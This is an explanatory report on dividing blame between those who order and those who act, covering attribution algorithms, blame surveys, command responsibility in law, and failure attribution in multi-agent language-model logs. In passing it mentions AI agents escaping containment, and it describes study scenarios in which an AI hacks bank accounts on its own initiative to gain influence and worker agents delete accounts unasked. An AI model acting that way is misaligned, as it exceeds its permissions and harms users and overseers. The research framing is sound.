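A more recent project involving Mao allows for this. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' judgments with those of human experts. In one of its stories, a general orders an artillery strike on one of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. The general doesn't know that workers are inside building A. The platoon leader does, but orders a strike on A, and the soldier who carries it out also knows about the workers.

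Mao and Gratch's algorithm would start with the soldier, excuse him under D9, and stop at the platoon leader, because he could have met the general's order by hitting building B. Yu and colleagues instead ask about each of the three separately, with "high", "medium", "low" and "no" as the possible answers. The soldier can then share the blame for firing on people he knew were there, without the platoon leader being excused.

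The algorithm could be changed to allow similar answers. It could keep a list of everyone it passed on the way up, instead of replacing each name, and record what each one knew, whether they objected and what choice they had. In the original dialogue, the list would contain Lopez, who obeyed without comment; the sergeant, who warned the lieutenant and then passed on the order; and the lieutenant, who heard the warning and insisted. Someone would still have to decide how much blame each of them deserves, but they would have the information they need.

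### Missing orders and unfinished plans

The algorithm can follow an order up the chain only if the log contains it. If the log contains Lopez's acceptance but not the sergeant's order, Lopez seems to have agreed to something that nobody obliged him to do. D7 then applies, and the judging agent infers that Lopez intended to move the squads and overlooks the sergeant's part. A judging agent should therefore use D7 only when it has grounds to believe that the log is complete.

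Commanders can also express their wishes without giving an order. A manager might remark that it would be convenient if a certain file disappeared, and a worker might then delete it. The remark doesn't clearly fit any of the six speech acts in the dialogue record. Recording it as a request would create an obligation under Mao and Gratch's rules, since it came from a superior. If it were recorded as information instead, there would be no obligation and the worker would take all the blame.

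Outcome coercion depends just as much on the plan. If whoever wrote the plan had forgotten to include the sergeant's option of sending one squad, every listed way of supporting unit 1-6 would have split the troop, and the blame in the variant would have moved up to the lieutenant. Adding an option can move the blame back down, even if no sensible sergeant would have chosen that option. A judging agent should therefore count only options that the subordinate knew about and could reasonably have used.

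Language-model agents often have no complete plan to consult. In the delegation case that Nian and colleagues describe, the agent's add-on was selected while the task was running, and the log didn't record the selection. Nobody could have listed the options in advance. An investigator would have to reconstruct them from the tools available to the agent at the time, and would probably miss some.

C10 and C11 presume that everyone knows the usual effects of an action, which is also doubtful here. Solozobov points out that an orchestrator has authority over its workers but can see little of their reasoning, while a worker controls the operation but lacks the wider context. The orchestrator may not know that "clean up the folder" will delete the only copy of a file, and the worker may not know that the file matters. For these systems, it would be safer to presume only that each agent knew what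 was in its input when it acted.

### Can anyone order an autonomous agent to do anything?

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it is a mistake to assume a commander can limit an autonomous subordinate's choices, as everything so far has done. He wrote in August 2026, after reports of AI agents escaping their containment and gaining unauthorised access. He bases his argument on promise theory, an account of cooperation between independent agents, proposed in 2004 in connection with CFEngine, a program for managing data centres.

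Its basic principle is that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. One agent can influence another only if the sender offers something and the receiver accepts all or part of it. An order that the receiver hasn't agreed to accept is an *imposition*, which Burgess compares to throwing a ball at someone who can catch it or let it drop.

From this Burgess derives the Downstream Principle, that the receiving agent has the final say over the outcome. He applies it to AI agents in which a coordinating program connects a language model to other software tools. The model is responsible for accepting its prompt, and the coordinating program is responsible for acting on the model's reply, even an inappropriate one. Burgess argues that neither has to accept what it is sent, because software agents have no authority over one another, and that attempts to push responsibility back to the sender will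 end in "frustration and conflict".

In the army dialogue, this would leave the lieutenant responsible for speaking, the sergeant for accepting the order and passing it on, and Lopez for accepting it and moving the squads. Responsibility for the split would end with Lopez because he was the last to receive an order, as it does under the last-actor rule.

Burgess is right that, in software, a worker that can refuse is often the last safeguard against a bad instruction. If judging agents always excuse the worker, its developers have little reason to make it check its instructions. He is also right that agents from different organisations may have no authority over each other.

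The principle can also count against an orchestrator. If a worker recommends deleting an account and waits for approval, the orchestrator becomes the receiver and has to answer for approving the deletion. But if the worker deletes the account as soon as it gets the order, the orchestrator has nothing to approve.

The same argument would imply that people never coerce each other, since the sergeant could also have refused, and so could someone facing a robber. Burgess accepts that subordination depends on mutual consent "even under threat of force", but it doesn't follow that a person who consents under threat deserves the blame for what happens next. An order can reduce someone's choices without controlling his body, and Mao and Gratch's account requires only that.

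Promise theory also covers subordinates. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess (2026) gives a promise to follow another agent's orders as one example, and says that agents who promise to follow a leader give up some of their autonomy. He writes that an agent with no choice but to depend on another has "promised away its own independence". He is discussing reliance on a single supplier, but the remark applies equally well to a worker built to obey one orchestrator. The worker's developer accepted the orchestrator's orders in advance, so the worker doesn't make a new decision each time one arrives.

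The rest of Burgess's account blames receivers less than the Downstream Principle suggests. He says that agents without autonomy are fully determined by their users, that an AI agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it, and that negligent policies might shift the balance of blame. He doubts that investigators will usually find a single culprit. In the April paper, he separates causal responsibility from culpability, which he regards as a human judgment that promise theory can't settle. So one can agree that the harm required the worker's acceptance and still blame the orchestrator more.

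A worker's blame should therefore depend on how free that particular worker is to refuse, which its operator can test. Suppose the operator sends it 100 orders to delete accounts that are clearly in use. If the worker questions 60 of them, it was capable of objecting, and D9 excuses it too easily when it says nothing. If it questions none, its "yes" shows very little about choice, and the orchestrator should answer for the order. The developer who built a worker that can't object may also deserve some of the blame, but the algorithm would never trace blame to the developer because it stops at the top of the plan.

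## Dividing blame between the one who ordered and the one who acted

Mao and Gratch's algorithm assigns blame to one agent, but the people they surveyed about the company chairman and his vice president gave both characters substantial blame in every story. Thirty people judged each story, scoring each character's blame separately from 1 (little) to 6 (lots).

| What happened before the program harmed the environment | Chairman | Vice president |
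|---|---|---|
| She proposed the program and cited a report that it was harmless, and he agreed | 3.00 | 3.73 |
| She warned him of the harm, and he ordered her to start the program | 5.63 | 3.77 |
| She also proposed a harmless but less profitable program, and he gave the same order | 5.63 | 3.23 |
| She described a harmful and a harmless way to run it, he told her to use either, and she picked the harmful one | 4.13 | 5.20 |

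The chairman got 2.63 points more for ordering a program he knew to be harmful than for approving one he thought was harmless. The stories differed both in what he knew and in whether he gave an order or only agreed to a request, so the scores don't show how much each difference mattered.

The vice president got almost the same score in those two stories. Knowing about the harm should have raised her blame and having to obey should have lowered it, so the two effects may have cancelled out. When she proposed a harmless alternative before obeying, her score fell by about half a point, but the chairman's didn't rise. His score may have had little room to rise, since 5.63 is already close to the maximum. Still, people don't seem to split a fixed amount of blame. A method that did so would have to add to the chairman's share whatever it subtracted from the vice president's.

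Letting her choose changed the scores much more. Compared with the story in which she only warned him, her score was 1.43 points higher and his was 1.50 lower. His score was still 4.13, which is higher than hers when she obeyed a direct order.

Most participants also blamed the chairman without thinking he meant harm. After reading that he had heard the warning and ordered the program anyway, 20 of the 30 said he didn't intend to harm the environment, yet his average blame rating was 5.63. People seem to treat harm that a commander knowingly accepts much like harm that he wants.

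All the participants were computer science graduate students or staff at one American university. Mao and Gratch list only the averages, so readers can't rule out that the half-point drop for objecting was due to chance. The scale started at 1, so a participant who thought someone blameless still had to give a 1.

### Ranking people instead of naming one

In *Using Qualitative Reasoning for the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*, Tomai and Forbus (2008) used the same four stories to test a program that ranks people by responsibility. The program avoids numbers because attribution theory describes amounts, such as how strongly one person coerced another, but gives no principled way to measure them. A program can still work out that one person faced more coercion than another.

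The program first places each person in one of four groups:

- people who caused the harm without foreseeing it
- people who foresaw it but didn't intend it
- people who intended it under coercion
- people who intended it freely

The program ranks anyone who freely intended the harm above everyone else. It defines intention loosely, inferring at least some whenever a person is certain of a result and goes ahead. It therefore puts the chairman who ignored the warning in the top group, whereas Mao and Gratch's algorithm gave him a low degree of responsibility.

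Within a group, the program ranks people by blame where there is a reason to separate them. The vice president who passed on the mistaken report ranks above the chairman who believed her, because she was closer to the source of the mistake. The vice president who proposed an alternative ranks below the one who only gave a warning, because her reluctance shows that the chairman put more pressure on her.

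Tomai and Forbus have a separate rule for the chairman who said "either way". They say that a person in authority has *abdicated* it if he knows a subordinate's act might cause harm and doesn't steer her away from it. He then shares responsibility for the harm, but gets less blame than a chairman who orders it outright. He also gets less blame than the subordinate if he didn't know what she would choose.

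The eight characters in the four stories form 28 pairs. The program ranked 21 of them, and all 21 rankings matched the participants' average scores. It left the other seven undecided. Four of these compared the two people who relied on the mistaken report with the two vice presidents who obeyed after giving a warning, and the program can't weigh a lack of foresight against coercion.

The program's perfect score on 21 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because sixteen of them follow from the single rule that people who freely intended harm rank above everyone else in blame. Tomai and Forbus also built the program after Mao and Gratch had collected the scores, and they didn't test it on new stories.

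A ranking is enough for many purposes, such as helping an engineer decide whose decisions to examine first. But a court that sets fines needs numbers, and Tomai and Forbus acknowledge that a ranking can't show whether somebody is blameworthy enough to report.

### Deciding and carrying out

In the company stories, the chairman had both the power to decide and authority over the vice president. In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues (2020) tried to study the power to decide separately from authority. They told 144 people about an oil spill closely modelled on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. One company made all the decisions about installing a faulty rig, another installed it and a third owned it. Participants rated each company's blame from 0 to 100, giving the deciding company 78.8, the installer 60.8 and the owner 46.5.

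Participants also had to divide 100% of the blame between the three companies. They gave 44% to the decider, 32% to the installer and 22% to the owner. Converting the three separate scores into shares of their total gives a very similar split of about 42%, 33% and 25%. A judging agent could therefore score everyone separately and convert the scores into shares only if somebody needs them, for example to split a bill. Separate scores also show how much blame each person deserves, which shares don't. Two people who each deserve a score of 90 would get shares of 50% each, and so would two people who each deserve 10.

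In the story, though, the deciding company had also leased the rig and failed to activate a safety device that would have prevented the spill. Some of its extra blame may have been for that failure.

Other studies found the opposite pattern, with more blame going to the person closer to the harm. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024), participants judged a person who did something harmful on instruction to be more of a cause, more blameworthy and more deserving of punishment than the person who gave the instruction. *Hierarchical causal chaining* (Chomos, 2018) surveyed 528 people about a top manager and a middle manager whose actions together led to wrongdoing. Respondents tended to hold whoever was closest to the wrongdoing most culpable, but their judgments depended most on whether each manager had a choice and could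 foresee the result.

Chomos's result helps explain the others. People tend to put more blame on the last actor, as they did in the Zurich delegation experiment, but they can blame the commander more if the commander knew about the harm and left the actor no choice. An instruction from one person to another is also not necessarily an order. Someone who does harm just because another person told him to has a much weaker excuse than a vice president whose chairman has overruled her.

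How directly someone causes harm may affect punishment more than blame. In a second study, Cheung and colleagues added a later event, so that the second person's act no longer caused the harm directly. Participants then thought both people deserved less punishment, but didn't find either less blameworthy.

### Credit goes to different people

A judging agent can't just reverse its method when the outcome is good. Gantman and colleagues tested this with their own version of the company story, in which the chairman decides on a program and the vice president plans and carries it out. As a side effect, the program either harms or helps the environment. Participants rated how much blame or praise each person deserved and how much each had intended the side effect, and the researchers averaged the two ratings into a responsibility score.

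| Responsibility, from 0 to 100 | Environment harmed | Environment helped |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman, first study (56 people) | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| Vice president, first study | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Chairman, repeat study (164 people) | 73.2 | 29.0 |
| Vice president, repeat study | 63.9 | 54.1 |

In the repeat study, participants gave the chairman somewhat more responsibility than the vice president for the harm, but only about half as much as her for the benefit. They would have fined him 66% of his monthly income for the harm and rewarded him with 30% for the benefit. For her, the fine was 52% and the reward 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

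Gantman and colleagues conclude that people judge a decider morally and see the person who carries out the decision more as part of the machinery. Another possible explanation is that the vice president did the work in both cases, and people like to reward work. Gantman and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which participants put most of the blame on the chief executive when a risky investment failed, but shared the praise among everyone involved when it succeeded.

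These experiments make the algorithm's treatment of the lieutenant who says only "support unit 1-6" look worse. It gives him all the credit for the reinforcement, although people would probably give much of it to the sergeant and Lopez. But the chairman didn't intend to help the environment, whereas the lieutenant wanted unit 1-6 reinforced. Nobody in the experiments ordered a good result on purpose, so they don't show how people would share the credit in that case.

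### When an AI gives or follows the instruction

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies in which one of the two agents was an AI. British and American participants read that a user named Henry Brown had talked to a widely used AI, which then hacked hundreds of accounts at a bank. They rated how much Brown and the AI were each to blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

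When Brown told the AI to get money by breaking into the bank's accounts, his average blame score was 86.7 and the AI's was 47.4. When he asked it only to "generate money quickly" and it chose hacking on its own, his average was 49.7 and the AI's was 73.7. So it mattered a great deal who chose the means, as it does in Mao and Gratch's plans. But the algorithm would have assigned blame only to the AI in the second case, because Brown's request did not force it to commit a crime.

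The wording may have exaggerated the difference, because the version in which Brown chose the means calls him "a malicious user", while the other calls him just a user.

In a third version, Brown gave no instruction and only mentioned that he wanted to fund a political campaign. The AI concluded that money would increase its own influence. Brown's average blame score was still 49.4, almost the same as when he asked for money. It's hard to see why he deserves that much blame. The average may hide disagreement, though. In the first of the five studies, where Brown also asked only for money, the standard deviation of his blame scores was about 35 points, so some people must have blamed him heavily and others hardly at all.

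Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking.

| Who instructed whom | Instruction | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructed AI | Hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| AI instructed human | Hack the bank | 57 | 87 |
| Human instructed AI | Get money | 50 | 74 |
| AI instructed human | Get money | 26 | 94 |

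Participants blamed a human more than an AI in either position. They treated being told to hack the bank as a fairly good excuse for an AI but a poor one for a human. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see a human as free to refuse and an AI as under its user's control. That would also explain why their participants saw the human instructor as the main cause when the hacker was an AI, while Cheung and colleagues found the reverse with two humans. But Carro and Lagnado didn't measure how much control participants thought each agent had. And when an AI instructed a human in their study, it had no authority over that person, so the result doesn't show how people would judge an employee whose boss is a program.

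In another study, Brown got less blame for asking only for money when the story described the AI as two parts, which is awkward for anyone who runs a system of several agents. The parts were a language model that planned the hack step by step and a tool that carried out the steps. The tool got 79, the language model got 70 and Brown got 28. He had got about 50 for the same request when the story described a single AI. His score fell even though participants scored each agent separately and didn't have to make the scores add up to a fixed total.

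A company could therefore make its own instructions look less important by presenting its software as many cooperating agents. Participants again tended to blame the last actor, here the tool, more than the model that directed it. Splitting the AI made little difference when Brown dictated the hack himself, and he scored 93.

Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the scenario. In one version, the developer found before release that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, to get ahead of competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the security tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both, so skipping the tests did little to excuse it. The comparison isn't perfect, because Brown dictated the hack in the version where the developer knew and only asked for money in the other.

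Adding the developer lowered people's ratings of Brown, especially when he had asked only for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. So any of these scores may depend on whom the judging agent includes.

### Blaming leaders who weren't there

Some people blame a leader who couldn't have prevented the harm. In *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents*, Zemba, Young and Morris (2006) told American and Japanese students about a pupil who got food poisoning from a school lunch because the cook had left eggs out of the refrigerator. In one version, the principal retired after the incident and a new one took over. The Japanese students rated the new principal's responsibility at 2.16 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, while the Americans rated it at 1.29. The Japanese students were also more willing to cut the new principal's salary.

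Zemba and colleagues think that many Japanese participants blamed the school first and then extended the blame to whoever represented it. Consistent with this, the Japanese students also held the school more responsible, at 3.84 compared with 2.94, and students blamed the new principal more when they thought both that the school was responsible and that the principal represented it. In another study, with Japanese participants only, a driver for a shipping company hit someone while speeding. Participants blamed a manager who took over after the accident more if the driver had been on duty than if he had been driving privately.

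The difference between the countries is easy to exaggerate. A score of 2 meant "not much", so even the Japanese students didn't hold the new principal very responsible. Both groups blamed the cook most, with averages close to 4. The participants were students at one university in each country, about twenty years ago.

A judging agent that aims to agree with people has to specify which people. It also has to distinguish blaming leaders for their own decisions from blaming them as representatives of their organisation. A new principal may reasonably apologise on the school's behalf for a predecessor's decision, but punishing him can't correct a decision he never made. Likewise, if an operator replaces a faulty orchestrator after an accident, searching the new one for the old one's mistake is pointless.

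### Orders and obedience in criminal law

Criminal courts can't rely on local intuition to divide blame. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, has rules for every position in a chain of command. It covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression, so it wouldn't apply to a lieutenant who unwisely splits his troop.

Suppose an officer orders a soldier to shoot a prisoner of war, and the soldier does it. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the soldier is responsible for committing the crime and the officer for ordering it. Convicting the officer doesn't reduce the soldier's guilt, though a court can give them different sentences.

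Article 25 also covers a person who commits a crime *through* another person, whether or not that other person is guilty. If the officer had told the soldier that the rifle held blanks, the soldier might be innocent, but the officer would still be responsible for the killing. The last-actor rule would wrongly blame the soldier instead of the officer.

Vague wording doesn't necessarily protect the officer either, because Article 25 covers soliciting and inducing a crime as well as ordering it. If he remarks that it would be convenient if the prisoner disappeared, a court doesn't have to fit the remark into one of Mao and Gratch's speech acts. It can ask whether he used the remark, whatever its grammatical form, to get the prisoner killed, though that is often hard to prove.

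Under Article 33, a soldier can be excused for following orders only if he was legally obliged to obey, he didn't know the order was unlawful, and the order wasn't *manifestly* unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, and an order to shoot a helpless prisoner would almost certainly count too.

Under Mao and Gratch's rule D10, a soldier who protests before obeying shifts the blame to the officer, but the same protest can destroy his defence under Article 33. If he called the order a war crime, he knew it was unlawful and would have to plead duress instead, which Article 31 limits to threats of death or serious bodily harm.

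Both readings of the protest make sense, because it shows that he was unwilling and that he knew. A judging agent should record these as separate facts. Suppose a worker agent warns its orchestrator that an account is in daily use, gets the same instruction again and deletes the account. The warning is a reason to blame the orchestrator more, since it then knew the account was in use. It is also evidence that the worker could recognise a harmful instruction and carried it out anyway.

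The idea of a manifestly unlawful order could also help assign blame when workers follow every instruction. Under a test like the one in Article 33, a worker would not be to blame for following an instruction that looked normal, but the worker or its developer would be to blame if the instruction was obviously wrong. Someone would still have to define "obviously wrong" for each kind of task, preferably before an accident happens.

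### Commanders who gave no order

A commander can also be guilty for failing to act, even if he gave no order. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2025) summarises the doctrine of *command responsibility*, which appears in Article 28 of the Rome Statute. In general, a superior is liable if he had actual control over his subordinates, knew or had reason to know about their crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

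Under Article 28, a military commander is liable if he *should have* known of the crimes, but a civilian superior, such as a company manager, is liable only if he knew or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

The doctrine of command responsibility is controversial when the evidence of knowledge and control is weak. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines, including the Manila massacre. The prosecution presented no evidence that he had ordered the crimes or known about them. Yamashita said that the fighting had disrupted his communications and that he would have punished the men severely if he had known. Two Supreme Court justices dissented. Oimann and Salatino point out that the objection was about whether the usual conditions for blaming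 Yamashita had been met, not whether he felt responsible.

Mao and Gratch's algorithm has the opposite weakness. If soldiers kill prisoners on their own initiative while their officer watches, it finds no order and no coercion, so it blames only the soldiers. Tomai and Forbus's rule about abdicated authority does better, since it covers a superior who knows that harm is possible and does nothing. But it doesn't cover a commander who should have known and didn't.

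Commanders can also arrange for harm without giving an order. Gantman and colleagues describe a study in which a government caused a food shortage that led workers to attack a village. Participants held the government more responsible than the workers when it had caused the shortage deliberately to manipulate the workers, but blamed the workers more when it had not. An algorithm that searches for orders would not find one in either case.

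A judging agent could add a check similar to Article 28. Suppose an orchestrator asks a worker to find duplicate accounts, and the worker starts deleting them without being told to. The worker reports to the orchestrator after each deletion. The orchestrator can stop the worker at any time, but it lets 200 deletions go through.

The orchestrator had control, because it could have stopped the worker. It knew, or should have known, about the deletions from the time the first report entered its input, and a single message would have been a reasonable measure. The worker is still to blame for starting, but the orchestrator shares the blame for every deletion it could have prevented after that report, though not for the first deletion. If the reports had arrived only after the last deletion, the orchestrator would have had a good defence. If they had arrived in time but its operator had set it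 up to ignore them, most of its share of the blame should go to the operator.

This check requires a log that records the orders, what the superior learned, when it learned it and what it could have done at that moment. "Should have known" needs a limit, or every commander becomes responsible for everything its subordinates do, as under the top-authority rule. A reasonable limit is what a superior would have learned from the checks that people normally expect in that job.

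### Applying command responsibility to AI

Some legal scholars and philosophers want to extend command responsibility to military AI, especially to weapons that select and attack targets on their own, to close what they call a responsibility gap. If such a weapon kills civilians, nobody can sensibly hold it responsible, because it isn't a moral agent, but the humans may have lacked the control or knowledge that would make them responsible. This concern is about autonomy, whereas Shi's gaps come from the order in which people make their decisions. Ordinary criminal liability generally requires intent or recklessness and a direct causal link, which prosecutors could rarely show for a commander who only deployed the weapon.

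Command responsibility looks promising because supervising a subordinate can be enough to make someone responsible. Oimann and Salatino discuss a survey by Kneer and Christen suggesting that many people would accept this. Kneer and Christen asked people in Japan, Germany and the United States about a war crime committed by either a human pilot or an autonomous weapon. German and American participants held the commander more responsible when he had sent the weapon than when he had sent the pilot, while Japanese participants held him equally responsible in both cases. But participants held the commander who sent the weapon less responsible than the pilot who committed the crime himself. They were also fairly willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, which many philosophers consider absurd.

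Critics object that when a machine replaces a human subordinate, part of the responsibility may fall on no one. When a human subordinate commits a crime, he is responsible for the act and his commander is responsible for failing to prevent it. A machine can't be held responsible, and although the commander is responsible for deciding to use it, he doesn't necessarily take on all the responsibility a human pilot would have had for the deaths.

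Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, whom Oimann and Salatino cite, reply that this assumes there must be as much blame as if a human had done it, and that nobody has given a good reason to think so. The company stories fit their view, since the total blame changed from one story to the next. Some harms may leave less blame to assign. That isn't a logical gap, though it would be little comfort to the victims and would make autonomous weapons attractive to commanders who want to avoid responsibility.

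The conditions about control and knowledge seem a more serious difficulty. A commander of autonomous weapons could often make Yamashita's defence, that he didn't know what his forces were doing and couldn't have stopped them in time, and sometimes it would be true. In those cases it makes more sense to judge the commander's earlier decision to use a weapon he couldn't monitor or stop. If he knew of that limitation, or skipped the tests that would have revealed it, his lack of control during the attack is part of what he did wrong.

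Oimann and Salatino raise another concern, based on laboratory studies by Caspar and colleagues. Volunteers took turns as a commander who gave orders, an agent who carried them out and a victim who received painful shocks. The researchers estimated how much people felt in control from how long the delay between an action and its result seemed to them. Agents felt less in control when they obeyed than when they chose freely, and commanders felt less in control when they gave an order than when they delivered the shock themselves. Responsibility seemed to weaken for both the commander and the agent instead of passing from one to the other.

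Oimann and Salatino don't think this excuses commanders. People already hold human commanders responsible whether or not they feel responsible, partly to make them supervise their troops properly, and the same reason applies to supervising machines. But they do think it calls for caution, because if the law treats an AI as a subordinate, superiors may use it as a scapegoat and delegate more to machines than they should.

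That risk is greater when the commander is a program. An orchestrator can control its workers, receive their reports and fail to stop them, but no court can punish it. The judging agent should ask the same questions about the people who run the orchestrator. If they gave it the power to direct a thousand workers and assigned nobody to read the workers' reports, they should have known what the workers were doing.

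## Finding a faulty instruction in the logs of language-model agents

When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, its developers usually have a long log and want to know what to fix. *Failure attribution* means using the log to identify the agent responsible and the *decisive step*, where that agent made the mistake that led to the failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), experts needed about 31 minutes for each of the longer logs. Because the work is so slow for people, researchers have tried to get language models to do it.

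Identifying the decisive step shows a developer what to repair, but it doesn't show who deserves blame. Suppose a search agent copies a wrong date from a normally reliable website, and the task fails as a result. The agent's step is decisive because the right date would have saved the task, but the agent had no reason to doubt the website. An orchestrator that reads a worker's alarming reports and does nothing may also deserve blame, even if the decisive step belongs to the worker.

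### The Who&When benchmark

Most of this work uses Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks, and for each one experts marked a single responsible agent and a single decisive step. An error counts as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to go differently. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, write this as an indicator:

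Δ(i, t) = 1 if the task succeeds once agent i's action at step t is corrected, and 0 otherwise

The rule tests steps for counterfactual dependence, and if several have Δ = 1, the benchmark's answer is the earliest of these causes.

Of the 184 logs, 126 come from CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team of agents for each task. The other 58, which are longer, come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialised agents.

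The simplest method puts the whole log into one prompt and asks a model which agent was at fault and at which step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original 2025 tests, this method identified the right agent in 51 to 54% of cases and the right step in about 13%.

Later methods are much more accurate. FAMAS reruns the failed task many times and compares the runs statistically. GraphTracer is a small model trained specifically for failure attribution. Wang and colleagues' own method, CHIEF, reorganises the log into a graph of causes before looking for the mistake. The table gives the accuracies that Wang and colleagues report when the judging model is also given the correct answer to the task.

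| Method | Right agent, Magentic-One logs | Right step, Magentic-One logs | Right agent, CaptainAgent logs | Right step, CaptainAgent logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log in one prompt | 50.0% | 5.2% | 61.1% | 13.5% |
| FAMAS | 62.1% | 41.4% | 55.6% | 23.8% |
| GraphTracer | 74.9% | 28.6% | 76.6% | 50.0% |
| CHIEF | 77.6% | 29.3% | 76.8% | 52.0% |

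When CHIEF is not given the correct answer, its accuracy in naming the agent at fault falls to 72.4% on the Magentic-One logs, while its step accuracy stays at 29.3%. On the other logs, the two figures fall to 68.8% and 45.6%. FAMAS found more of the decisive steps in the long logs, but it used about 432,000 tokens per log, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) claims the best step accuracy so far, with gains over the previous best of 3.45 percentage points on the Magentic-One logs and 4.40 on the CaptainAgent logs. There are only 58 Magentic-One logs, so a gain of 3.45 points means two more correct answers, and the order of the leading methods could easily change on a new set of logs.

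Faulty instructions are hard to find partly because logs can be incomplete. Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with the inputs included. Their log-reading agent, which used OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, identified the agent at fault in 54% of cases from the outputs alone, and in 66% when it could also see the inputs and a description of the system. The share of cases in which it identified the faulty step rose from 17% to 30%. Newer models may do better, but they can't recover an instruction missing from the log.

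### One deleted file under three rules

The rule for choosing the answer determines whether an orchestrator can be at fault. Suppose three agents handle a user's request to delete a file called notes_old.txt.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Tells the worker to delete notes.txt |
| 2 | Worker | Moves notes.txt to the trash |
| 3 | Checker | Approves the deletion, which empties the trash |

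The worker sees only the orchestrator's instruction. The checker also sees the user's request and has to compare it with what is in the trash.

Under the Who&When rule, the orchestrator is at fault. The task would have succeeded if the orchestrator had given the right file name at step 1. It would also have succeeded if the checker had rejected the deletion at step 3, because the system could still have restored the file. But the rule picks the earliest decisive error, so it assigns the checker no blame. Since an order comes before the act that carries it out, the rule will often pick whoever gave the order.

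Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch a mistake and can still correct it, they place the fault at the step where that agent fails to do so. The checker, not the orchestrator, is then at fault for the lost file.

The answer changes again if the worker deletes the file permanently, because the checker can no longer restore it. If the worker could not have known that the name was wrong, failure became inevitable when the orchestrator gave the instruction. If the worker could also see the user's request, it might have noticed the mismatch, so failure became inevitable only when it deleted the file. Blame for the failure caused by the same wrong file name can therefore fall on any of the three agents, depending on whether the system has a trash folder and on what each agent can see.

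Shifting blame from the orchestrator to the checker makes some sense for repairs, since a checker that doesn't compare file names will also miss other agents' mistakes. But a developer who repairs only the checker still has an orchestrator that writes wrong file names. Shifting blame this way would also let someone make an orchestrator look faultless by putting a checker after it.

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) allows more than one agent to be at fault. It gives a model 14 descriptions of possible errors, such as "An agent performed flawed or unreliable verification in the trajectory." For each one, the model first decides whether the log supports it, and only then names the agents responsible. The model's instructions are to leave out agents that only followed another faulty agent, unless their own action also contributed to the failure.

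For the deleted file, the model should name the orchestrator for departing from the user's request and the checker for flawed verification. Whether it should name the worker is less clear, because that depends on what "contributed" means. It makes more sense to read the word as requiring a mistake of the worker's own, such as ignoring a warning that the file was in use. If deleting the file were enough, the exception would cover nearly every agent that carries out a bad order, and the instruction would excuse almost none of them.

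| Rule | Orchestrator | Worker | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error (Who&When) | At fault | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| Missed chance to recover (Chen and colleagues) | Not at fault | Not at fault | At fault |
| Leave out mere followers (Qiao and colleagues) | At fault | Depends on what "contributed" means | At fault |

An attribution method that names only the orchestrator would be scored as correct for this log on Who&When and incorrect on TraceElephant. A score therefore partly measures whether the method assigns blame by the same rule as the people who labelled the logs.

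Naming several agents brings its own problem. When Qiao and colleagues used their method with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on Who&When, the share of responsible agents it found rose from 41% to 81%. But the share of its accusations that matched the experts' labels fell from 66% to 30%. It was naming nearly three agents per log, while the benchmark recognises only one, so some of the extra names may have been reasonable. For a developer with time to look at three agents, that might be a good trade. For a judging agent that punishes whoever it names, it would be a bad one. (The main results in *VerifyMAS* are F1 scores, which combine these two shares, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies above.)

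### How CHIEF searches a log

CHIEF, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, uses a language model for each stage of its search but doesn't read the log straight through.

1. **Divide the log into subtasks.** The model looks at two similar tasks with worked solutions, proposes a division, and checks it against what the agents did. For each agent in a subtask, it records what the agent observed, thought, did and obtained.
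2. **Link the parts.** It connects subtasks, agents and individual steps. A link between steps records which output of one became the input of another. In the example, such a link carries "notes.txt" from the orchestrator to the worker.
3. **Write a test for each subtask.** The test states the goal, what had to be true beforehand, what evidence to check and what would count as success. Failed tasks rarely come with a verdict on each stage, so the model has to supply its own.
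4. **Search backwards.** Starting from the last subtask, it flags those that fail their tests, then the agents in them whose behaviour doesn't fit, then those agents' suspicious steps.
5. **Separate causes from consequences.** It asks whether each suspicious step went wrong by itself or inherited an earlier mistake, and it discards errors that an agent later corrected.

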